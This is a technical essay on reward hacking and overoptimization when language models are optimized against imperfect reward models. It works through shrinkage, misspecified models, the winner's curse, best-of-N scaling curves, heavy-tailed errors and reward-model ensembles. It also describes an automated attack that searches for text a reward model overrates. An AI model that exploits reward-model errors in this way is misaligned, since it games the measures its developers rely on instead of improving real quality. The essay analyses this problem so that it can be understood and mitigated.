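A more accurate estimate of the noise would hardly help, because the faulty responses raise the overall variance of the errors only from 1 to 1.04, which lowers the shrinkage weight from 0.50 to 0.49. A safety margin doesn't help either. One commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests subtracting five standard deviations of uncertainty from each estimate, but this agent is equally uncertain about every response, so the faulty one still ranks first. The margin would work only if the agent were less certain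 about the faulty responses.

Checking a random sample is unlikely to reveal the problem unless the sample is very large. Developers who compared 1,000 random responses with their true rewards would have a 10% chance of finding a faulty one. For a 95% chance, they would need about 30,000.

### Is "use a better prior" an answer?

In this model, a better prior can solve the problem completely. Suppose the agent knows that one response in 10,000 has an extra 20 points added to its score. By Bayes' rule, a response scoring above about 10.9 is more likely to be faulty than good. The agent values a score of 20 at zero, picks the best ordinary response, and gets about 3.1 from 100,000 draws.

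The result depends on the size of the rare error and what the agent believes about it. If the agent expects the error to add 40 points when it really adds 20, it will mistake most of the faulty responses for extraordinarily good ones and choose one of them. An agent with a vaguer belief, that rare errors vary widely in size with a standard deviation of 20, distrusts any score above about 7 and avoids the faulty responses. But if the rare error added only 4 points, the best faulty responses would score about as high as the best ordinary ones, and the agent couldn't tell them apart by score alone.

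The agent's beliefs don't have to be perfect. If its expected reward for every response is within ε of the value that correct beliefs would give, it loses at most 2ε in expected true reward, because it may overrate the response it picks by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) prove related bounds on what decision makers lose when they treat an approximate posterior as exact.

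The simple bound requires the beliefs to be nearly right about every response the search could pick, not just on average. In the model above, the agent's estimates are off by about 0.001 on average, but by 10 for the responses it chooses.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth responds to the objection that rationality requires maximizing expected reward given one's beliefs. He argues that the axioms of decision theory require only consistency, so an agent can obey them while maximizing a terrible utility function. He also doesn't think it helps much to add that the agent should learn people's preferences, since that seems no easier than constructing a good proxy.

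The immunity theorem therefore applies only if the formal target matches the true reward and the beliefs are accurate about the responses a search will reach. Advice to use a better prior helps when someone can say what the current prior leaves out, such as a known bias toward length or the possibility of rare, large errors. If nobody can, the advice only restates the problem, because it moves the unknown errors from the reward to the prior.

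## What if the reward estimate is wrong without being noisy?

Random noise averages out with enough data, but a policy chosen by optimization can perform far worse than estimated even when the data contain no noise. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They look at analysts who fit a model to past decisions, use it to find a better policy, and report the improvement the model predicts.

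Analysts may defend a reward estimate by arguing that the model is accurate and stable, that past decisions were random, that the model family contains the true model, or that they used separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. The paper gives two examples in which the model predicts a large improvement that doesn't exist, one where only the claim about the model family is false and one where all of these claims are true.

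Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a decision based on a misspecified model. A reward model can be accurate on the comparisons people made and still be wrong about the responses that optimization selects.

### A line fitted to perfect data

In the first example, someone must choose a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at t₀ = 0.99, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited data in which every level is equally common, and every outcome is exact. The only mistake is the model, a line through the origin that predicts an outcome of βt.

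Least squares gives the slope

β = average of (t × outcome) / average of t² = ((1 + t₀)/6) / (1/3) = (1 + t₀)/2

which is 0.995 here. By the usual standards the fit is excellent. The mean squared error is about 0.003, and the line explains 96% of the variance in outcomes.

| Treatment level | Predicted outcome | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.505 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
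| 1 | 0.995 | 0 |

Up to the peak, the line underestimates the outcome by at most 0.015. About 98% of the squared error comes from the last hundredth of the range. Because the line slopes upward, the analyst chooses t = 1, expects 0.995 and gets 0. The average outcome in the old data was 0.5, so the optimized choice does much worse than picking a level at random.

The treatment level could stand for answer length, if longer answers are better until they turn into padding and raters have seen very little padding. A weak search, such as best-of-N with a small N, would probably miss the last hundredth of the range, but full maximization selects a point there.

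The paper acknowledges that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. The example needs one because it has only one dimension. When options differ in many ways, as written responses do, there are many rare combinations for which a model can greatly overestimate the reward without losing much accuracy overall.

### What the corrections do to the line

Shrinkage doesn't change the choice, because any positive slope leads to the same one. If the analyst halves the slope, the model still makes its highest prediction, 0.498, at t = 1. The shrinkage formula wouldn't halve the slope anyway, because with no noise it gives the estimate a weight of 1, which leaves it unchanged.

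Pessimism fails because the posterior is too narrow. Suppose the analyst has 10,000 records and treats the small misfit as random noise. The posterior standard deviation of the slope is then about 0.001, so the true outcome at t = 1 lies almost 1,000 standard deviations below the prediction. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a lower bound of 0.993 × t, which, like the prediction, is highest at t = 1. More data would narrow the posterior further, shrinking the penalty toward zero.

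In a similar example from *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016), the model's assumption about the errors is wrong. The true value is 0, but as the sample grows from 250 to 5,000, the posterior narrows around −0.056. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) makes the general point that posterior intervals from a misspecified model do not usually have their stated coverage, even in large samples.

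Economists call the parameter value at which a wrong model fits best its pseudo-true value. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian who knows the distribution of the data perfectly should act on that value. They find that doing so is justified only under special priors, for which the model's error is negligible. Someone with such a prior must keep believing that the error is as small as possible even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. Seemingly small changes to the prior remove the justification for acting on the pseudo-true value.

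Andrews and colleagues also propose an interval around the pseudo-true value that widens as the model fits worse and doesn't shrink to zero with more data. This is better than an ordinary posterior interval, but its guarantee holds for priors that, roughly speaking, treat errors in all directions alike. In the treatment example, nearly all the error lies in the narrow stretch where the optimizer goes, so a measure of overall misfit would be small.

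Sample splitting changes nothing either. It worked for a short list of options because the second half of the data contained direct measurements of the winner. Here the analyst uses the second half to fit a second model. With unlimited data both halves give the same line, so the second model also predicts 0.995. In general, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows that the expected prediction equals

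true value of the policy + average model error on the policy's choices

Splitting the data prevents the policy from exploiting random errors in the evaluation model, but it doesn't remove errors that both models make on the same inputs.

An analyst who suspected a drop could fit a line with a bend, recover the true curve and choose 0.99. As with a better prior, this depends on someone thinking of it, and the straight line is accurate enough that there is little reason to try it.

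### When shrinkage creates the error

A richer model family is more likely to contain the truth, but using one doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Developers have to restrain a flexible model to stop it from fitting noise, and the paper's second example shows that this restraint, called regularization, can also create bias.

Refugees arrive at one of two locations, A or B. Each has a characteristic x, which averages zero and could be a measure of education. The expected outcome is b × x wherever the person goes, so no assignment policy can do better than any other. The analyst fits

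outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

where t is 1 for location B and 0 for A. This family contains the truth, with β₂ equal to b and the other two coefficients equal to zero.

Almost all past refugees went to B. For them t is 1, so x and tx are equal. The data are therefore clear evidence that β₂ and β₃ add up to b, but give little evidence of how b divides between them. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty is b² if all of b goes to β₂, but only b²/2 if half goes to each, so ridge regression splits b evenly.

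The model's prediction for B is still b × x, which is correct, but its prediction for A is only half that. The error barely affects overall accuracy because so few people went to A. But if b is 1, a person with x = −1 has an expected outcome of −1 in both places, while the model predicts −0.5 at A. The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A. The model predicts an average gain of about 0.2 × b, and a model fitted to fresh data predicts nearly the same gain because it splits the credit in the same way.

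Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage that, with normal noise, gives the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero. The result doesn't contradict the Bayesian guarantee, which holds on average over the problems the prior describes. This prior treats an effect of x everywhere and an extra effect of x at B as equally plausible. In the example only the first effect exists, so the prior produces a misleading estimate.

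The paper proves that the model's error can shrink to zero as the data grow while the false gain stays above about 0.13 × b. In that proof, A's share of past assignments also shrinks. If the share stayed fixed, enough data would separate the two effects. The result matters most where an optimizer can always find options rarer than those in the data, as it can with written text. If informativeness and length nearly always occur together in its training data, a regularized reward model could divide credit between them in the same way.

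### Gains where none were possible

The examples are stylized, so the three researchers also simulated refugee matching in the United States. One proposed method predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then chooses the assignment with the highest total. Published studies had estimated from model predictions that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

The simulation has 43 locations and draws refugees' characteristics and locations from the proportions reported in one of those studies. Each person's chance of finding work is the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Swapping two people between locations may change who finds work, but it doesn't change the expected number employed, so all assignments that fill every location have the same expected employment.

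The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees. They generated 250 test groups of 1,000 new refugees, used the models to assign each group, and evaluated the assignments. Using the original study's model-based method, they estimated gains of around 60%. The models had passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration.

All three kinds of model they tried showed false gains. The largest came from boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and tend to overfit. The researchers then retrained each model on 250 random resamples of its training data, a common stability check. This reduced the boosted trees' false gain but left it large, which suggests that noise caused part of it. Resampling did not reduce the false gain at all for a heavily regularized logistic regression, probably because each retrained model had the same systematic error. A type of random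 forest designed to reduce bias lost most of its false gain, although it still had large errors in other versions of the simulation.

To see how common the practice is, they searched ten years of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's original paper. They started with 875 papers, used a language model to narrow these to 111, and read those in full. Fifty-five fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision, and reported the improvement. All but two evaluated the improvement with a model.

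Thirty-five of the 53 used the same model for optimization and evaluation. Twenty-five defended their results by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability, while only five made any correction for the winner's curse. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey covers a single journal. It shows that the usual evidence for the reported gains would look much the same if the gains were false, but it doesn't show that they were false.

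### Checking against real outcomes

The paper recommends evaluating a new policy on real outcomes instead of predicted ones. If past decisions were partly random, some people will by chance have received what the new policy would have given them. Inverse propensity weighting uses their outcomes and gives more weight to choices that were rare in the past:

estimated value = average of (π(choice) / π₀(choice)) × observed outcome

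Here π₀ is the policy that produced the data and π is the new one. Suppose a lottery sent 10% of refugees to A and 90% to B, and the new policy would send everyone to A. The method leaves out the people at B and counts each person at A ten times. It doesn't require a model of outcomes. If the analyst knows the old probabilities and chose the new policy without using the test outcomes, the estimate is right on average.

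This would expose the error in both examples. In the first, a policy that picks levels at random from the top hundredth would match one old record in 100. Those records have an average outcome of 0.5, but the line predicts 0.99. In the second, the people with a negative x who happened to go to A did no better than similar people at B.

The drawback is noise. If all 43 locations in the simulation were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 test refugees would match the new policy by chance. An employment rate based on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The simulated estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful. The researchers call this the "medium data" problem, because there is enough data to fit a convincing model but not enough to check it.

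Doubly robust estimation reduces the noise by starting with the model's predictions and correcting them with the weighted errors on the matched cases. If the old probabilities are known, the estimate is right on average even when the model is wrong.

The team behind one of the original refugee studies used these methods on real records in response to the criticism. Their results, in percentage points of employment, include the following for Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, with 95% intervals in brackets:

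| | Model prediction | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Updated data | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original results. They suggest that regularization may have made their models understate how much the right location matters for each person. So regularization can bias estimates in either direction. They also defend the Bayesian model they used on the updated data, arguing that posterior means are right on average if the prior is reasonable.

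Their estimates of the gain are all positive and show no sign of an illusion as large as the simulated one. But the estimates range from 1.6 to 20.7 points across the variants, and several intervals include zero. The real data can't rule out a moderate overestimate, which is the difficulty the critics described.

### The old data must contain the new choices

Inverse propensity weighting can't recover outcomes that nobody observed, so it requires the old policy to give some probability to every choice the new policy might make. This condition is called positivity or full support. In the treatment example, a policy that always picks exactly t = 1 fails this condition in practice, because a finite set of randomly drawn levels would not include exactly 1.

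Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the resulting bias equals the missing reward on choices the old policy never made. The formula in effect counts those choices as worth zero. In one of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose 60% of the bad policy's choices never occur in the data and each is worth −1. The estimate leaves out that loss of 0.6, so even with unlimited data it values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one.

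If all rewards were positive, the same method would undervalue unseen choices instead. This is awkward for language models, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change human preferences but could change whether the optimizer favors or avoids unseen responses. Sachdeva and colleagues consider banning unseen choices, predicting their rewards with a model, or allowing only policies that rarely make them. They found restricting the policies particularly effective. Predicting the rewards brings back the risk of systematic error.

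*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that language models meet the condition in principle, because they give every possible response a probability above zero. But a response with a tiny probability will almost never appear in the data. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate reweighting generally takes about e^KL samples, where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old one. Best-of-N with a thousand draws has a divergence of 5.9, so it needs about 370 samples. A divergence of 20 would require almost 500 million.

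*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the gap between a model's first answers to competition mathematics problems and its answers after feedback. The logarithm of the probability ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole response, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 10^61. The paper calls weighting whole responses infeasible.

Ackermann and colleagues instead use the weights to retrain the reward model. They argue that a reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses, it would then learn the best approximation for those responses and a worse one for the trained policy's responses. Their method periodically retrains the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy is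 likely to produce.

This required no new labels and gave better results than standard RLHF on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But it can only reweight comparisons that people have already made. A comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' probability ratios, so if each response has become ten times as likely, the comparison gets a hundred times the weight. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the treatment example, moderate reweighting toward high levels would lower the predicted outcome, but the line would still point to t = 1.

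Another approach is to decide in advance to choose only policies that can be tested on the old data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) selects policies partly for their chance of showing a statistically significant improvement under inverse propensity weighting. The policy with the best chance stays close to the old one and has a small expected gain. Beyond that point, raising the expected gain makes the improvement harder to confirm.

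## What happens as the search for high scores grows stronger?

A line can fit its data almost perfectly and still give the highest score to the worst available treatment. A full maximizer would choose that treatment, while a weaker search would often stop at a much better one. Developers with an imperfect reward therefore have to decide how hard to optimize it.

### Lists, samples and training

When a company chooses among five versions of a web page, its worst possible mistake is to pick the worst of the five, and it can test all five again. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N adds candidates, but the reference policy still limits the result because best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N. A response that the reference policy produces once in a billion attempts will almost never appear in a thousand samples.

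Training can go much further because each round starts from the policy the last round produced. Suppose developers train a policy to imitate the best of ten of its own responses, then repeat the process with the new policy. If the policy learns each new distribution exactly, two rounds match the best of 100 responses from the original policy, because each of the ten responses compared in the second round is already equivalent to a best of ten. Six rounds match the best of 1,000,000, even though each comparison involves only ten responses.

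In practice, training isn't always the better optimizer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. One possible reason is that the best-of-64 version could visit many more websites.

### Best-of-N on the fitted line

The treatment example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows what happens as N grows. Each draw is a treatment level between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely. The fitted line slopes upward, so best-of-N returns the highest level drawn. Averaging the true outcome over the distribution of that highest level gives

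expected true outcome = (1 − 0.99^N) / (0.01 × (N + 1))

| Draws | Predicted outcome | True outcome | Chance of landing past the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 | nearly 100% |

The average true outcome peaks at 0.875, with 14 draws. Up to that point the faulty model is useful, and its prediction is close to the truth. Between 100 and 1,000 draws, the prediction barely changes, but the true outcome loses most of its remaining value. Six perfect rounds of imitating the best of ten would reduce the true outcome to 0.0001. As before, shrinking the slope would change none of these choices.

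Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. In this example it is 14. To find it in general, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses. The winner's percentile in best-of-N has density N × u^(N−1), so anyone who knows the average true reward at each percentile can calculate the winner's average true reward for every N without generating more text.

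The same paper also states a theorem that the expected true reward of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. The reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses are worth 0 below the 50th percentile of proxy score, 1 from the 50th to the 99th, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-N then earns 0.49 on average with one draw, 0.90 with ten, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so the expected reward turns twice. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

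Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from a set of responses that have both proxy scores and true rewards. They suggest getting the true rewards from a stronger, more expensive reward model or a language model acting as judge. This calibration is needed only once, but the set has to contain the responses that cause trouble. In the treatment example, a set of 100 random records would have a 37% chance of including none from the last hundredth of the range. HedgeTune would then favor drawing as many samples as possible.

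Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scorers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. They used soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses a higher probability. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, tuning how strongly the selection favored high scores produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

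They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning the strength of the search limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, tuning could stop the search at the peak. If a proxy disagrees with the true reward throughout, the best setting is to not use the proxy and return an ordinary response.

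### Where the usual relationship ends

Scott Garrabrant used a similar idea to explain extremal failure. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an early version of his classification, the simplest example is a proxy that takes whole-number values from 0 to 1,000. The true value equals the proxy except at 1,000, where it is 0. The two are strongly correlated, but the correlation is useless at the proxy's maximum.

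His more realistic example starts with a true value and a proxy that follow a correlated normal distribution. He then removes all points outside a circle, because no real option can be extreme in both respects at once. To put numbers on it, let both quantities have a standard deviation of one, let their correlation be 0.8 and let the circle have a radius of 5. The circle removes so few points that someone fitting a line to the data would still predict

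true value = 0.8 × proxy

At a proxy value of 4.9, the line predicts a true value of 3.9. But any point inside the circle satisfies proxy² + true² ≤ 25, so the true value at that proxy value is at most √(25 − 24.01), or about 1.0. At the highest possible proxy value, 5, the true value is 0, the same as for an average option.

The expected true value rises with the proxy, peaks at about 2.7 when the proxy reaches about 3.7, and then falls. Sampling rarely goes far past this peak. The best of a million draws typically has a proxy value of 4.2 and a true value of about 2.4, and only about one draw in 45 trillion has a proxy value above 4.9. A policy could reach that level after fourteen rounds of imitating the best of ten draws, if each imitation were perfect. An optimizer that could adjust the proxy directly would push it straight toward 5.

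Shrinkage does not help, because the fitted line is already the shrinkage formula for this example. It reduces a proxy value of 4.9 to 3.9, which correctly adjusts for the noise, but the result is still about four times too high. An analyst who knew about the circle could calculate the true curve and stop near 3.7, but a million random records would include almost none above 4.2 to suggest that the circle exists.

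### The 2022 scaling curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure overoptimization of language-model rewards systematically. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed during optimization.

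The labels had no random errors, since the response labeled as better was always the one the gold model scored higher. The proxies were still imperfect because they were trained on limited data and most were much smaller than the gold model.

In nearly all conditions the gold score first rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, two simple formulas fitted the gains:

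best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is the proxy's initial usefulness and β is how quickly it loses that usefulness. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at 100 draws, the whole gain would disappear by about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with 60,000.

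The simple noise model predicts the linear term of the curve, α × d. The best of N normal scores grows roughly with the square root of log N, and therefore roughly in proportion to d. If noise makes up a fixed share of every score, the true reward also grows in proportion to d, but with a smaller slope. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional failure. They attribute β, which bends the curve downward, mostly to extremal failure.

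This division is an interpretation that they didn't test separately. They acknowledge that causal failure, such as crediting length for the quality of informative answers, would look the same as regressional failure in their data. So even the α part of the shortfall may include systematic error.

Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data also helped. The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

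Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. The relationship between gold and proxy scores was much more similar across the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. A given divergence thus represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods. A policy can also change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score.

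### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. If developers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

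σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, applies because a policy close to one that has no information about rewards can't favour good responses very strongly. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so on average it can't do better than the best of those 2pM.

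The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It covered 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57.1% for one that grew in proportion to M. With noisy labels, the log M curve fitted this proxy slightly better than the √log M curve. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the √log M curve fitted best.

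Whichever of the two is right, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. In the theoretical formula with p equal to one, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The useful amount of search grows faster than the gain, because the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons support roughly ten times as many draws. A fixed divergence budget that suits one dataset will be too tight or too loose for another.

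The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. In the construction that comes closest to the bound, the proxy is a posterior mean based on correct beliefs, so increasing the divergence budget eventually stops helping but never hurts. The decline Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy that is wrong about the responses it ranks highest. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold scores, which developers don't normally have. They confirmed the rule for best-of-N and for exponential tilting computed from samples, but left actual policy training to future work.

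### Light and heavy tails

How often very large errors occur can also affect whether strong selection is harmful. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as the value grows. Returns on financial assets are a familiar example, while normal distributions have light tails.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy that equals the true reward plus an independent error, when only responses that score above a threshold are selected. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than that of the true reward, the expected true reward eventually falls back to the average of the reference policy. This can happen even if the error averages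 zero, because extreme errors become so much more common than extreme quality among high-scoring responses that selecting for high scores no longer selects for quality.

Despite its name, "catastrophic Goodhart" is only as bad as not optimizing at all. It fits the weak form of Goodhart's law described by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, in which further optimization is useless. In the strong form, further optimization is harmful. They find that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

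A heavy tail also lets a policy reach a high average score with little divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the chance that an ordinary response scores above x is 1/x³. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average score by about 15. Its divergence is 0.15, less than that of best-of-two. A policy that scores above 10,000 on 0.1% of its responses achieves the same average with a divergence of 0.02. If the high scores come from errors independent of quality, quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed score, but whether training finds them depends on how the training proceeds.

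### What a known heavy tail would restore

Shrinkage with a single weight fails here, but a chooser who knows the shape of both distributions can do better, as in the AI Safety Camp team's example. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean zero and standard deviation one. The error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails and a standard deviation of 1.73. With the normal quantity now being the true reward instead of the noise, Tweedie's formula becomes

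expected true reward = −(slope of log p(score))

where p(score) is how common each score is. The expected true reward climbs to about 1.0 at a score of 3.3, then drops to 0.4 at a score of 10. The informed chooser picks the response with the highest expected true reward, usually one with a score near 3.3, and ignores the more extreme ones. The table compares this with choosing the highest score, and with a light-tailed normal error of the same standard deviation.

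| Draws | Normal error, highest score | Heavy-tailed error, highest score | Heavy-tailed error, correct posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

The correct posterior mean prevents the collapse, but it doesn't restore the gains that light-tailed error would allow. After about 100 draws, more search brings almost no further gain. Larger samples contain better responses, but their scores don't distinguish them from ordinary responses with large errors.

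The chooser must also know whether the true reward or the error has the heavy tail, and can't learn this from the scores, however precisely their distribution is measured. If the true reward followed the t distribution and the error were normal, the distribution of scores would be exactly the same. But a response with a score of 10 would then have an expected true reward of 9.6 instead of 0.4, and the highest-scoring response would be the right choice. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the quality of high-scoring responses or know about it in advance.

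The same limit applies to methods that adapt to the observed scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the score distribution for each prompt and uses the estimate to decide how strongly to favour the best-scoring responses. Its scores have a maximum, and "heavy tail" means that many responses score close to it, which differs from how Kwa and colleagues use the term. In that case, the method weights responses roughly in proportion to their scores, which is cautious. If high scores are rare, it uses exponential weights, because finding an outstanding response may take an aggressive search.

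Hsu and colleagues tested their adaptive method with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. Ordinary best-of-N often gained true reward at first and then lost some of it. A consistently cautious method avoided the loss but stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached higher peaks than the cautious one without the later decline. Hsu and colleagues note that the tail estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 draws and that their rule for turning it into weights is a heuristic. A rare high score can also come from either an excellent answer or a scoring error, and these call for opposite strategies.

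### When the error depends on the quality

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

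Kwa and colleagues also used an automated attack to search for text that Starling would score too highly. The best result scored only about 2 points above the average response, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in these models, though a stronger search might have found worse examples. Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors have light tails, because the study didn't measure true rewards.

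Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which the theory rules out if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Optimizing for a large error may bring out features that make a response worse. But they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the two they tested.

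They give an example in which a small dependence between error and true reward is enough to make most high-scoring responses mediocre. True rewards are again normal with standard deviation 1. Mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, receive a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others receive no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses can score above their true reward. At a score of 3, about nine in ten responses are mediocre, and at much higher scores nearly all of them are.

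The expected true reward approaches 1 as the selection threshold rises, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error in their favor to score highly. Their point still stands, since the true reward would have grown without limit if the error on good responses had been equally large. In this example, strong selection fails because the reward model is more accurate about good responses.

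*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between the true reward and the error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal, their correlation changes how fast the true reward grows under selection, but the true reward keeps growing as long as it varies more than the error. For any jointly normal pair, the expected true reward is a linear function of the score, so this kind of dependence can't make it rise and then fall.

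In one heavy-tailed example, the error tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest, so strong selection for high scores drives the true reward to its minimum. With one choice of parameters, responses that score above 20 have an average true reward of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for an ordinary response. A lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster in this example, because a given large error then indicates an even worse response. Choosing the right correction therefore requires knowing which responses have large errors, as well as how often such errors occur.

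## Can disagreement between reward models reveal the errors?

A standard reward model gives no margin of error, so developers can look for unreliable scores by training several reward models that differ in some random way and comparing their scores. Researchers call the group an ensemble and each model a member. If one member scores a response highly and the others score it poorly, the high score is probably a mistake.

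### Turning several scores into one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- Take the mean.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The earlier example of a rare feature that adds 20 points to a response's score shows how the rules differ. Suppose five reward models agree about the response except for this error, and λ is 0.5. The table shows how much each rule raises or lowers the response's combined score.

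| Rule | One member makes the error | Four members make it | All five make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +4 | +16 | +20 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Mean minus penalty | −28 | −16 | +20 |

The lowest-score rule and the penalty work as long as at least one of the five members is free of the error, but they can't correct an error that all five share. They also take more points than the mean does from a good response that one member underrates. If that member scores it 20 points too low, the response loses 4 points under the mean, 20 under the lowest-score rule and 36 under the penalty.

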